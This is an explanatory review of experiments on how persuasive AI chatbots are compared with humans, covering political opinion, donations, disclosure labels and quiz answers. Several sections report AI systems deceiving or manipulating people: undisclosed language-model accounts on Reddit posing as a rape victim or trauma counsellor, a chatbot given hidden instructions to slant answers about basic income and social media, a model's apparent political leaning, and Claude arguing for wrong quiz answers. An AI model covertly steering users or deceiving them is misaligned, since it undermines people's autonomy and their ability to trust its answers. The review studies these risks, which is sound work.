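Among people who opposed the policy position at first, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human persuader, depending on the group.

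Some of these people would have crossed the midpoint without hearing any argument. Hackenburg and colleagues do not report in their main text what share crossed after the control conversation. In the conspiracy experiments, that share was only about 2%, but those participants had chosen a theory they already found credible. It could be considerably higher for policies on which many people have mild opinions.

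Suppose 10% of people in each group would have reversed their position without being persuaded. Persuasion would then explain reversals in 38% of the people who talked with the AI, and in 14% to 24% of those who talked with a human. The AI's lead of 14 to 24 percentage points wouldn't change, because the same 10% is subtracted from both groups. The comparison between AI and human persuaders is therefore better supported than the claim that AI can win over nearly half of its opponents.

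### Ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers asked the listeners for their opinions again, and 2,782 people from the three political experiments answered. A median of ten months had passed since their conversations.

| | Right after the conversation (points) | At follow-up (points) | Plausible range at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

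In a follow-up, the AI's effect had shrunk by more than 85%, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's lead over the human persuaders had fallen from 5.6 points to 1.5. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, but it used the same questions and analysis as the original experiments.

In the 2025 political experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If the remaining effect had kept shrinking by 60% a month, it would have been too small to measure after ten months. The fading therefore probably slows, with most of the effect disappearing early and a small part lasting. This comparison is rough because the two sets of experiments used different models and participants.

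Hackenburg and colleagues point out that politeness towards the researchers or careless answers can't easily explain an effect that lasted this long. This is convincing for the part that lasted, but less so for the other 11 points, some of which could have been politeness that wore off as soon as the survey ended.

They had also considered whether the AI's effect might fade faster than the human one. Long, rapid messages leave people little time to think of objections, and opinions formed without much thought tend to be less stable. The follow-up gave no sign of this. The AI kept 14% of its effect and the human persuaders kept 5%, but the human figure is too uncertain to tell whose effect lasted better.

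The argument's effect eventually faded for most people. For someone who uses a chatbot to think, this could be reassuring if the argument was bad or worrying if it was good. People may have forgotten the facts or heard good replies from others in the meantime, but a rating on a scale can't show which.

### Asking for money

People can change a stated opinion without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment measured donations. The researchers worked with AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had collected £824,297 for the charity Save the Children from 2016 to 2023. Listeners talked with one of 18 AppcoUK canvassers, with Claude Opus 4.6, or with an AI that discussed a neutral topic. They then received a £1 bonus and chose how much to give to the charity. Claude was instructed to explain what a donation would achieve in practice.

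People gave about 21 pence more than the control group after talking with Claude, and 7 pence more after talking with a canvasser. The researchers describe the AI as more than three times as effective. The gap of about 15 pence is well established, but the ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. At the upper end, the AI would have been less than twice as effective.

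Claude's advantage came mostly from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with Claude than with the canvassers, and donors gave about 13 pence more on average. Listeners also rated Claude above the canvassers on all 14 questions about how their partner had tried to persuade them, including whether the partner had stirred their emotions and helped them make a plan. Because the ratings were so uniform, they probably reflect a good overall impression more than 14 separate skills.

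About four and a half months later, the researchers gave people another £1 bonus and the same choice, and detected no effect of either conversation on donations. This matters less to a charity than to a political campaign, because the charity keeps the first donation. It is a bigger problem for charities that depend on monthly gifts, which people can cancel.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that giving away part of a pound may reveal little about real donations. AppcoUK's own figures support the objection. Its donors gave an average of about £36, presumably of their own money, while people in the experiment gave away pennies they had just received. A canvasser's skill may lie in getting a reluctant stranger to make the larger commitment.

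### What a paid conversation leaves out

The experiments were designed for a fair comparison by text, but some of the rules held people back. Hackenburg and colleagues turned off copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, and human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. Outside the experiment, a campaign worker can prepare answers in advance and send them in seconds. If the AI's lead comes from the number of claims it makes, rather than from wit or empathy, prepared answers might let people recover a good part of it, though nobody has tested this.

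The canvassers were also outside their usual setting, since they normally talk to people in person, and someone standing on a doorstep is harder to dismiss than a message. This disadvantage may be small, because Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text, although watching a recorded message differs from meeting someone.

Every listener was also talking with a stranger. People often hear political arguments from friends and medical ones from their doctor, whom they trust for reasons unrelated to how many facts they present per minute. A chatbot that is more persuasive than an unknown canvasser may still be less persuasive than a listener's relative. Chatbots could also be more persuasive outside a study, since some people now consult the same one every day and may trust it more than they would an anonymous study partner.

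Finally, the listeners had agreed to take part for about £12 an hour, and many took part several times. The AI's lead was just as clear in their first sessions, and it held in 45 of the 49 subgroups the researchers checked. But these checks can't cover people who would never have started the conversation.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that this is the main difference between the experiments and politics. One campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted answered its chatbot. If everyone who answered had moved by 12.9 points, the average shift across all the targeted voters would have been about 0.2 points, before any of the effect faded. The campaign also reported that 10% to 20% of those who answered kept talking for an hour or more.

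Tadepalli also looks for an effect in the election results, but this argument is weaker than the one about the response rate. Republicans paid for about 90% of the advertising made with AI, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in important races. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because an advertisement made with AI can't answer a viewer's objections, and many other things can explain a polling error.

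Linch reaches a similar conclusion. He places current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional at general persuasion, which includes building relationships and holding attention. He gives more weight to the apparent lack of large effects in the world than to the experiments. Simon also accepts that the models are persuasive but expects real influence to be harder to achieve.

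Linch also describes a test outside the laboratory, in which researchers in Zurich secretly had GPT-4o reply to people on r/ChangeMyView, a section of Reddit where users post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Its accounts changed minds more successfully than about 98% of real users. The same model had scored at about the 78th percentile in an OpenAI test where contractors only rated the quality of such arguments. Some of the Reddit replies were written as if by a rape victim or a trauma counsellor, so the higher score may partly reflect lies that an approved experiment would not permit.

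Users of that forum, like the paid listeners, had chosen to hear the other side, as has anyone who asks a chatbot to argue against them. A campaign's messages have little effect on the many voters who ignore them. The experiments with paid listeners may therefore be a better guide than the election results to how a chatbot affects someone who has opened the conversation and is reading the replies carefully.

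## Whether it matters that people know the arguer is a machine

In their experiments pitting debaters against chatbots, Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell listeners which they were facing. People who open a chatbot at home know they are talking to a machine. That knowledge could make them warier of an argument or more willing to listen to it, and researchers have found some evidence of both. To test its effect, researchers usually keep the arguer the same and change only what people believe about it.

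### Fewer objections to a machine

In the experiments about morning and evening exercise, Tomaino, a marketing researcher at the University of Florida, and co-author S. Jung told some participants they were talking with an AI chatbot and others they were talking with another participant. A language model wrote the replies in both cases. People who thought their partner was an AI argued back less and were more persuaded.

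In their messages to a supposed AI, participants openly disagreed less often, used fewer negations and fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position.

Psychologists call this kind of reply counterarguing, and Tomaino thinks it protects an opinion because it makes people find reasons for what they already believe. Suppose a man who prefers morning exercise reads that evening exercise relieves stress. If he only reads, every new reason he sees supports evenings. But if he replies that he is more motivated in the morning, he has to think of a reason to prefer mornings, and the next objection will make him look for another. He may finish with a better case for his view than he had at the start.

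In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than people. Many said that it couldn't really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in its programming. Tomaino and Jung propose that people enjoy changing someone's mind and try less hard when they think they can't. The belief that a chatbot won't budge is often wrong. In the debates that Jiang and colleagues studied, the chatbot usually conceded more than the person did.

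### Three tests of the explanation

Tomaino and Jung then tried to remove the difference in three ways:

- They told participants that the AI could be persuaded. People argued with it more, and its advantage over a supposed human shrank.
- They gave participants the goal of persuading their partner, with the same result.
- They replaced the conversation with a one-way message that nobody could answer, and the AI lost its advantage.

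These tests are better evidence than a correlation between arguing and resistance, which could arise because stubborn people argue more and change their minds less. But each test may have changed something besides arguing. An AI that is open to persuasion may also seem less authoritative, and a single message may give people less to react to than a conversation, which leaves less room for any difference to appear. Tomaino's summary of the work also gives the direction of the effects but not their size, so it supports the explanation but can't show how much it matters that people know the arguer is a machine.

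The effect may be larger than the experiments suggest if some participants didn't believe they were talking with a person. In the debates run by Salvi's team, people who faced GPT-4 correctly identified it about three times in four, according to the magazine Reason. If many of Tomaino's participants also disbelieved the human label, the two groups differed less than the researchers intended.

Salvi and colleagues also found that people agreed more with their opponent afterwards when they believed it was an AI. They speculated that losing to a machine hurts a person's pride less. That might explain part of Tomaino's result, although it doesn't obviously explain why the advantage shrank when people aimed to persuade their partner. Salvi's result is weaker evidence because the researchers did not assign people's beliefs about their opponent. Someone who met an unusually good argument may have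 changed their mind and then concluded that only a machine could have written it.

### Experiments in which the AI label did not help

Other experiments have found that labeling a chatbot as an AI makes no difference, or that it makes the chatbot less persuasive. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports an experiment with 955 people who held either a conspiracy belief or some other belief without good evidence behind it. A language model argued against the belief using facts. The researchers presented it to some people as an AI tool and to others as a human expert, and also varied whether it wrote in a human-like conversational tone. Confidence in the beliefs fell in every version, with no significant differences between versions.

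*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs not because of but despite being perceived as AI* reports an experiment in which people who thought they were talking with an AI felt more pressure on their freedom to decide for themselves than people who thought they were talking with a human. They also saw their partner as less neutral, by about half a standard deviation. They seem to have counterargued more, the reverse of what Tomaino found, but this difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.06).

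*Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of research on AI and health information, reports the main result of what appears to be the same experiment, by Ballot and colleagues. Among 554 people, belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories fell after a conversation with the model, and fell further when they thought they were talking with a human.

The average may hide different reactions to the AI label, which could reassure some people and put others off. Within the AI group, people who thought of machines as objective tended to see their partner as more neutral (a correlation of 0.51) and to change their beliefs more (0.33). These are only correlations, and people who trust machines may differ in other ways that make them easier to persuade.

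The evidence on written messages is also mixed. Stanford University (2025) describes four experiments in which everybody read the same case against their own view, for example an argument against vaccination for people who favoured it. The researchers had prepared the texts, but told some readers that people had written them and others that AI had. In the first two experiments, readers were more receptive to the opposing case when they thought it came from AI. In the third, they were more willing to share it and look for further information. However, the review of health research describes work by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset this.

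### Debates in which suspicion made people more critical

*The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (de Wynter and Yuan, 2025) reports that people criticised a model's arguments more when they knew or suspected that AI was involved. De Wynter and Yuan asked people to debate a model on a subject of their choice, preferably one they felt strongly about. The subjects ranged from cats and dogs to legalising cannabis. Ten debates used the ordinary ChatGPT of the time, and another 28 used GPT-4 Turbo with a set of debating rules, such as when to challenge a claim and when to concede.

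Of the people who debated the version with rules, 11% said they had changed their minds, compared with 3% for ordinary ChatGPT. The 11% would be three people out of 28, but the 3% can't be a share of the ten ChatGPT debates, because one person out of ten would be 10%. There were too few debates to compare the two versions reliably or to measure how much suspicion protects people.

Five professional annotators then read the transcripts without knowing that some of the speakers were models. In the debates between people and models, they rated 51% of the models' arguments as particularly good, compared with 31% of the people's. This fits the idea that arguments look better to readers who don't suspect a machine, but none of the annotators knew, so there is no comparison with readers who did.

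The same project tested whether models could also judge debates. Four models scored the arguments in each transcript and named a winner. On average, they named a winner whose arguments they had not scored higher in 41% of cases, compared with 27% for the annotators. The models also favoured the second speaker, naming it the winner 62% of the time, compared with 37% for the annotators. In the debates with people, the second speaker was always the language model.

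De Wynter and Yuan conclude that a model can argue convincingly without understanding the debate. But the annotators often disagreed about who had won, so some of the models' apparent errors may reflect debates with no clear winner. The models used as judges dated from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, someone who argues with a chatbot and then asks it who won should not give its answer much weight.

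### How far the results fit together

Most of these results can be true at once, because the experiments compared the AI with different kinds of people. In Tomaino's experiment, the supposed human was another participant, someone with no special knowledge who might well change their mind. In the experiment with 955 people, the supposed human was an expert. Arguing with an expert may seem about as pointless as arguing with a machine, and people may also trust an expert more than a stranger in a survey. Either effect would remove the AI's advantage over an ordinary participant.

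The topics differed as well. Anyone can answer an argument about exercise from their own experience, but they may have no reply to a detailed rebuttal of a claim about vaccines, whoever they think wrote it. If so, a label that discourages people from arguing back will matter more for opinions than for factual disputes.

Researchers also measured different things. People can be critical of an argument without resisting it, since they can find several faults in it and still think it is mostly right. Being receptive to an opposing view, which the Stanford experiments measured, doesn't have to lead people to accept it.

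Knowing that the arguer is an AI may make people argue less, which helps the AI, and make some of them trust it less, which hurts it. The balance would depend on the subject, the listener and the human used for comparison. People can't argue back during a one-way message, so the first effect would disappear, which would explain why the AI lost its advantage there. But the Stanford readers also received one-way messages and were more receptive to AI, so people's willingness to argue back can't fully explain the results. A better test would describe the partner to different people as an AI, an ordinary person or an expert, and have each version argue about both opinions and facts.

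Beliefs about the partner may have affected the comparison with champion debaters. Listeners found the slowed AI more human and, if Tomaino is right, may have argued back more for that reason. This could explain part of the AI's drop in persuasiveness, along with the smaller number of claims it made.

### Arguing back as a defence

A person who looks for replies to every point will be persuaded less by a misleading chatbot, but also less by one that is correcting a mistake. Telling users that a chatbot can be persuaded would probably make them argue more, but it wouldn't by itself help them judge which of their replies were good.

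Karpathy's experience fits the theory poorly, because four hours of building his argument should have made him hard to persuade. But the model had helped with much of that work. People may be harder to persuade when they have thought of their reasons themselves than when a chatbot has supplied them, though Tomaino's experiments did not test this.

The effect of the label could also change as people get used to chatbots. Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* raises the question of how public trust in AI will develop and whether this will affect its power to persuade. Tomaino's explanation depends on a more specific belief, that a chatbot's position is fixed. People who have repeatedly seen a chatbot change its position under pressure may stop believing this and start arguing with it as they would with a person.

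### Reddit users who were not told

Readers had no reason to think about AI in the University of Zurich experiment on r/ChangeMyView, which Linch cites as a test outside the laboratory. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models. The accounts did not disclose this, although the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI-generated text. The researchers counted the comments' deltas, which are marks that users can award to replies that change their views.

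The researchers tested three kinds of reply. The first used only the user's post. The second also used personal details, such as age, gender and political leaning, which another model had guessed from the user's earlier posts. The third came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. According to the researchers' unpublished draft, the first kind succeeded 17% of the time, the second 18% and the third 9%, compared with about 3% for ordinary users. The personal details added only one percentage point, consistent with the British political experiments.

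The draft also reported that users had never raised the concern that AI might have written the comments. In the debates by Salvi's team, most people who faced GPT-4 recognised that it was an AI. But they were in an experiment and had been asked to guess, while the Reddit users were reading a forum where they expected to find people.

The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only after it had ended. The moderators made it public in April 2025 and complained to the university, and Reddit said it would take legal action. After the protests, the university said the researchers had decided not to publish their results.

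Without a full paper and its data, outsiders can't check how the researchers chose posts, handled deleted ones or calculated the rate for ordinary users. That rate may include many quick comments from people who made little effort to persuade anyone. A delta is also a single public acknowledgment. Users didn't rate their views before the exchange, and no one followed up to see whether the new view lasted.

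The experiment also cannot show that secrecy made the replies more persuasive, because the researchers hid the use of AI on every account. Some accounts had invented identities too, such as the trauma counsellor, which gave readers false reasons to trust them. To measure the effect of telling people, the researchers would have needed a second group of accounts that posted the same kinds of reply with an AI label and no invented identity.

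## Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued unannounced

Unlike the Reddit users in the Zurich experiment, people who open a chatbot know they are talking to a machine, but they can't see the instructions its owner has given it. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues wanted to know what an attempt that was harder to notice could achieve, so in 2026 they built their own chatbot service and gave it hidden instructions.

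They call it stealth persuasion when a chatbot works its arguments into conversations about something else. Most of the experiments described so far used overt persuasion, in which the conversation is openly about the disputed topic.

### Three groups on one service

The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. The chatbot looked and worked much like ChatGPT. It ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 as an option for harder tasks. Participants used it for four weeks before the experiment began, so that they would treat it as a familiar tool. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

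| Group | People | Chatbot during the eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth | 1,422 | Argued against their view of basic income when it could | Impressions of autumn |
| Overt | 632 | Ordinary | Argued against their view of basic income |
| Control | 1,106 | Ordinary | Impressions of autumn |

The model's hidden instruction was to mention basic income in passing when a conversation turned to jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty, and to add a sentence or two for or against it. The model could do this at most once per conversation, and only if there was a natural opening. A second model deleted closing paragraphs in which the mention seemed forced.

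Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and because it relates to many everyday questions. Both should have made persuasion easier. Participants also earned $4 for each week they held at least ten conversations, which gave the chatbot more chances to persuade them. But they had consented to a study that might expose them to persuasive information, so some may have been on their guard.

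### How seldom the subject came up

The team had expected basic income to come up with nearly everyone in the stealth group, but after five weeks it had come up with only a third. The researchers then added an economics story to the service's daily news summary and put suggested questions about money and the economy on its home page for all three groups. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had had at least one conversation that touched on basic income. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken another 11 weeks.

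Even with this help, the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's 92,308 conversations. It would have had fewer chances to bring up other political subjects. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the service and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%, while immigration came up in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%.

### The effect on everyone, and on those who met the topic

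After eight weeks, the stealth group's attitudes had moved 0.034 SD (0.05 points on a five-point scale) further towards the chatbot's side than those of people with the ordinary chatbot. The plausible range is zero to 0.069 SD, and the weekly single-question surveys detected no effect at any point. One overt conversation moved people by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much. On the yes-or-no version of the policy question, the overt conversation changed the result by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of stealth changed it by 1 point, which could easily be chance.

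The average effect in the stealth condition includes the 40% of people whose conversations never mentioned basic income. If the hidden instruction had no effect on them, the other 60% moved by 0.034 / 0.60 = 0.057 SD on average. That assumption is reasonable, but the instruction could have made the chatbot dwell on poverty or lost jobs without naming basic income. If this moved the 40% too, 0.057 SD is too high an estimate for the rest.

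Velez and colleagues had planned a stricter version of the same calculation. They counted only people who had heard the chatbot argue its assigned side, because it could mention a topic without doing so. When it opposed basic income, for instance, it often acknowledged the policy's benefits before expressing doubts. Among people who took the final survey, assignment to the stealth group raised the share who heard such an argument by 51 percentage points, which gives an effect of 0.068 SD. By either method, people exposed to the stealth argument changed their views less than a fifth as much as people who had the overt conversation.

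### A short paragraph spread over two months

The rarity of the topic explains only part of the gap. The stealth arguments were also very short. In a typical conversation where the chatbot raised basic income, the sentences that named it came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt conversation. People in the stealth group averaged about 2.2 such conversations, so they read roughly 120 words on the topic in eight weeks. The overt group read nearly twice as much in one sitting, from a chatbot that could answer their objections.

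The researchers also measured the two effects after different delays. They asked the overt group for its views immediately after the conversation, while people in the stealth group might have heard the argument weeks earlier. Among those whose conversations offered an opening for the topic within 24 hours of the final survey, the estimated effect on people who actually heard the argument rises to 0.14 SD, about two fifths of the overt effect. That analysis came after the fact and compares people who used the chatbot differently, so it is only suggestive.

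Nobody knows how long the overt effect lasted, because the team cancelled a planned second survey after seeing how small the stealth effect was. In an earlier experiment, reported in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot argue that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. It moved people by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and 0.21 points remained five weeks later. If the overt effect on basic income had faded at the same rate, after five weeks it would have been about six times the stealth effect, down from ten times. In the study with expert persuaders, most of the AI's effect had gone after ten months.

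Velez and colleagues give further but limited evidence that the stealth argument was weak, and not merely rare. They used people's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings each person would later provide. The third with the most predicted openings went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, yet the effect was no larger for people with more openings. However, if each persuasive conversation had added the same amount, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 SD further than the bottom third, which is too small a difference for the experiment to detect.

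In a trial before the launch, a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income moved people's views by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 SD with Claude Sonnet 5, so weak models do not explain the result.

### A hidden side on a topic people were discussing

In the four weeks before the main experiment, the team tried a different hidden instruction, which applied only when someone brought up social media. For about half of the participants, the chatbot argued that social media is good for mental health, discussed the harms only if the user mentioned them, and never disclosed that it was arguing for one side. For the rest, it gave a balanced account. The researchers paid everyone to discuss social media with the chatbot, so the topic was certain to come up, whereas basic income was not.

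The one-sided chatbot moved attitudes by 0.17 SD compared with the balanced one. The difference was 0.10 SD three weeks later and between 0.06 and 0.08 in the following weeks. After nine weeks it was 0.03 and no longer distinguishable from zero. The longest-lasting change was on a question of fact. People who had talked with the one-sided chatbot were less inclined to say that scientists agree social media is harmful, and some of that difference remained eight weeks later.

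The team did not preregister this test, which did not compare either version with no conversation. But the result complicates the paper's conclusion that a company would have to persuade openly to have a meaningful effect. These users knew the topic of the conversation but not that the model was arguing for one side, and the effect was five times that of the eight weeks on basic income. A hidden instruction seems to have little effect when the chatbot has to change the subject, and a good deal more when the user has already chosen it.

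### Whether the experiments overstate the danger

Velez and colleagues conclude from their main result that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies. Their evidence supports this well for the threat they tested, a company quietly adding an instruction on one issue. They picked a favourable topic, paid people to talk and changed the service to create openings for persuasion, and the effect was still close to zero.

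Such a campaign might also annoy users. The stealth group was slightly more likely to say that the chatbot seemed biased and was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it, each by about 0.1 points on a five-point scale. But they sent about as many messages as everyone else and trusted the service about as much, and a company would care more about that than about what people say they might do.

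The result is much weaker evidence about more determined attempts to persuade users. A company could let its model raise a subject more often, or slant its answers on many subjects in one political direction. Velez and colleagues argue that users or outside auditors could more easily detect either, which is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. A company could also train its model to persuade, which they acknowledge can make models more persuasive. They also point out that a very small average effect could matter in a close election.

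Stealth persuasion may work better on decisions people are about to make anyway. 虎嗅网 mentions an experiment in which a chatbot quietly promoted one of two books and 68% of people chose it, 18 points more than an even split. Few people have strong feelings about which of two unfamiliar books to read, so swaying that choice is much easier than changing a political opinion.

Someone who asks a chatbot for the best case against their view is in the same position as the overt group in this experiment, so the low figure for stealth persuasion is almost no guide to how much their view is likely to change. The overt figure is a better guide, though even that comes from people the researchers assigned to the conversation.

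Political conversations make up a small share of chatbot use but still involve many people. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, just over a month before the American midterm elections. About 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting. At that rate, someone with ten conversations a week would discuss an election about once every 20 weeks. About 0.01% of conversations included a request for a voting recommendation, while politics and social issues in the broadest sense made up 5.75%. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that millions of Americans are turning to AI for election information, and that chatbots have given them wrong facts about voting and recommended candidates.

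### Persuasion that nobody ordered

A chatbot can influence people without a hidden instruction to do so. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) looked for persuasive techniques in chatbots' answers to ordinary requests for information or advice. They took 40 popular questions from Reddit forums on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations of difficult subjects. A language model played the user in 15 styles, ranging from venting to arguing, and five models answered without being told to persuade. One of the five, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then checked the answers against a list of 40 techniques.

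It found at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 answers and in 63.4% of the 372 popular comments that people had written in reply to the same Reddit posts.

The figure for the models is less alarming than it looks, because the most common technique was "logical appeal", which appeared in 68.9% of the answers. Any answer that gives a reason for its advice could count, and most users would be annoyed by an answer that gave no reason. The study also had no real users, so it can't show that anyone changed their mind.

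Only 22.6% of the human comments used a logical appeal. People more often appealed to negative emotions or described what had happened to someone they knew, while the models gave reasons and evidence and framed the problem in a particular way. In the political experiments, models had been most persuasive when instructed to use facts and evidence. A chatbot's everyday answers therefore contain much of what makes its arguments effective when it is told to persuade, and a user who only wanted information has less reason to look for the other side.

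The voice study *The AI's Poker Face* measured opinions as well. In it, 616 British adults rated feminism on a scale from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far). Most then talked aloud with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The researchers told the model to hold one position with some people, the opposite position with others, and gave it no position with a third group. They never told it to persuade anyone. A control group only recorded their own views.

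When the model argued that feminism had not gone far enough, people's views moved 0.96 points in that direction compared with the control group. When it argued the opposite, their views moved 0.38 points the other way. When the model had no assigned position, their views still moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough". The model agreed with and flattered people in nearly every conversation, but this had no detectable connection with how far their views moved.

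The researchers think the model has its own leaning, which also made it argue one side better. It offered evidence in 98% of the conversations where it argued that feminism had not gone far enough and 88% of those where it argued the reverse. When people disagreed with its assigned position, it engaged with their reasons 83% of the time when arguing the first side and 24% when arguing the second. Yet people found it about equally persuasive on both sides, so they could not tell from how persuasive it seemed that it was arguing one side much better.

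The shift in the group without an assigned position has other possible explanations. The control group spent less time on the subject, and ten minutes of thought or a talk with a neutral person might have had a similar effect. Good arguments for one side may also be easier to find, or, after discussing the subject, people may have given the answer they thought more respectable. The study covers one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired.

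If the researchers are right about the leaning, it raises a different problem from the one Velez and colleagues tested. A leaning from training is present whenever a user brings up the subject, so the chatbot doesn't have to look for an opening. There is also no secret instruction for a whistleblower to leak, though auditors could still check the answers for a slant.

### The missing effects outside experiments

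Tadepalli thinks chatbots' influence isn't visible anywhere, though it should be by now if they persuade so well. Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants have volunteered their attention, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and treat the AI as a trustworthy source. Simon also calls persuasiveness the easy part, and argues that getting someone's attention is harder and shifting a view they already hold is harder still.

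Both are convincing about attention. The point about weak views is more doubtful, because the conspiracy experiments recruited people who believed a conspiracy theory and the election experiments included supporters of Donald Trump. Chatbots still had an effect on the most committed people, though a smaller one.

Tadepalli also looks at covert propaganda. OpenAI's first report on foreign operations that used its models described five of them, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how widely a campaign spreads. Some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. The scores fairly measure how little those campaigns achieved, but the campaigns mostly published posts, while the experiments found the largest effects in long conversations. OpenAI can also only report the operations it catches, and a campaign that attracted real followers might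 look more like ordinary politics.

*What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a review by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that extremist groups now use AI to expand recruitment and that state-linked actors use it to invent identities and get jobs at Western companies. It adds that such cases don't show how effective the influence is.

Election results can't settle the question either. Eight weeks of stealth persuasion produced a 1-point change in a yes-or-no vote, and the polling error that Tadepalli cites was about four times as large. Nobody could detect an effect that small in election results, even if it existed. The results do count against a very large effect.

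There is less agreement about the future. According to 虎嗅网, the Stanford sociologist Robb Willer, who has studied AI persuasion since 2022, suspects that people are already close to the limit of how much they can be persuaded. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) expects AI to far surpass the best human persuaders, perhaps soon, and considers this one of the most important risks from AI. An experiment that allowed two sentences per conversation is weak evidence for or against either prediction.

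### Seventy-three people out of 8,000

The most striking number in support of the sceptics comes from a test by researchers at Yale, who ran Facebook advertisements offering a dollar to anyone who would chat with an AI about politics. The advertisements reached about 8,000 people, and only 73 of them got through at least two exchanges. 虎嗅网, which takes the number from the *Science* news feature on AI persuasion, doesn't name the researchers. The test was probably part of the work of Chen, Kalla and colleagues, who were at Yale and studied what it costs to get voters into such conversations.

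Many of the nearly 8,000 people who didn't accept the offer probably scrolled past without reading it, and some may have thought a dollar from a stranger on Facebook was a scam. The 73 are 0.9% of those reached. Velez and colleagues had a much lower rate with their emails, which enrolled 4,423 people, or 0.09% of those invited. That rate doesn't show that 99.9% of voters don't want to use a chatbot.

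A campaign has to pay for all those people, whatever their reasons. Even so, Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods. They thought ordinary methods were still more powerful overall because campaigns can expand them much more easily.

If each of the 73 had moved by 0.36 SD, the average shift across the 8,000 would have been about 0.003 SD. The stealth chatbot moved each listener far less, but its average shift across everyone assigned to it was ten times larger because it already had an audience. Getting attention is the main obstacle for an outsider with a message, but the company that runs a chatbot gets it each time a user types a question.

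## People steered to right and wrong answers by a chatbot

Quiz questions and puzzles have known answers, unlike questions about basic income, so researchers can count how often a chatbot corrects people's mistakes and how often it talks them out of answers they would have got right. Some have also shown people a model's answer without reasons, which helps separate deference to the model from persuasion by argument.

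### A quiz with paid persuaders

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave 888 people a ten-question quiz and paid them for correct answers. The questions covered trivia, illusions and forecasts, and each had two possible answers. One group of 180 answered alone. The others chatted about each question with a partner, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024.

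For each question, the software randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Human partners earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for. Quiz takers knew that the partner could be a person or an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful".

| Partner and the answer it argued for | Share who chose that answer | Accuracy | Compared with answering alone (pp) |
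|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, right answer | 88.6% | 82.4% | +12.2 |
| Person, right answer | 85.1% | 78.0% | +7.8 |
| Claude, wrong answer | 45.7% | 55.1% | −15.1 |
| Person, wrong answer | 35.4% | 62.4% | −7.8 |

People who answered alone were right 70.2% of the time. Claude was better than the paid humans at correcting people and at misleading them.

The share of people who chose the partner's answer overstates the partner's influence, because people answering alone were wrong about 30% of the time anyway. Also, each question had two possible answers, so when Claude argued for the right one, the share who chose it should equal their accuracy. The paper reports 88.6% for that share and 82.4% for accuracy, and doesn't explain the difference. The benefit of honest persuasion may therefore have been somewhat larger than 12 points.

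Claude seems to have changed more answers when steering people to wrong answers than to right ones, but there were also more right answers to overturn. Out of every 100 answers, about 30 would have been wrong without help and 70 right. On balance, Claude corrected 12 of the 30 (41%) and overturned 15 of the 70 (22%). The higher correction rate could mean that people were easier to steer to the truth, or it could reflect guessing, which was probably common. Suppose 40 of the 100 answers came from people who knew, the other 60 were guesses, half of them right, and Claude changed only guesses. It would then have changed 12 of the 30 wrong guesses and 15 of the 30 right ones, so the truth would have had no advantage. The published averages are consistent with both explanations.

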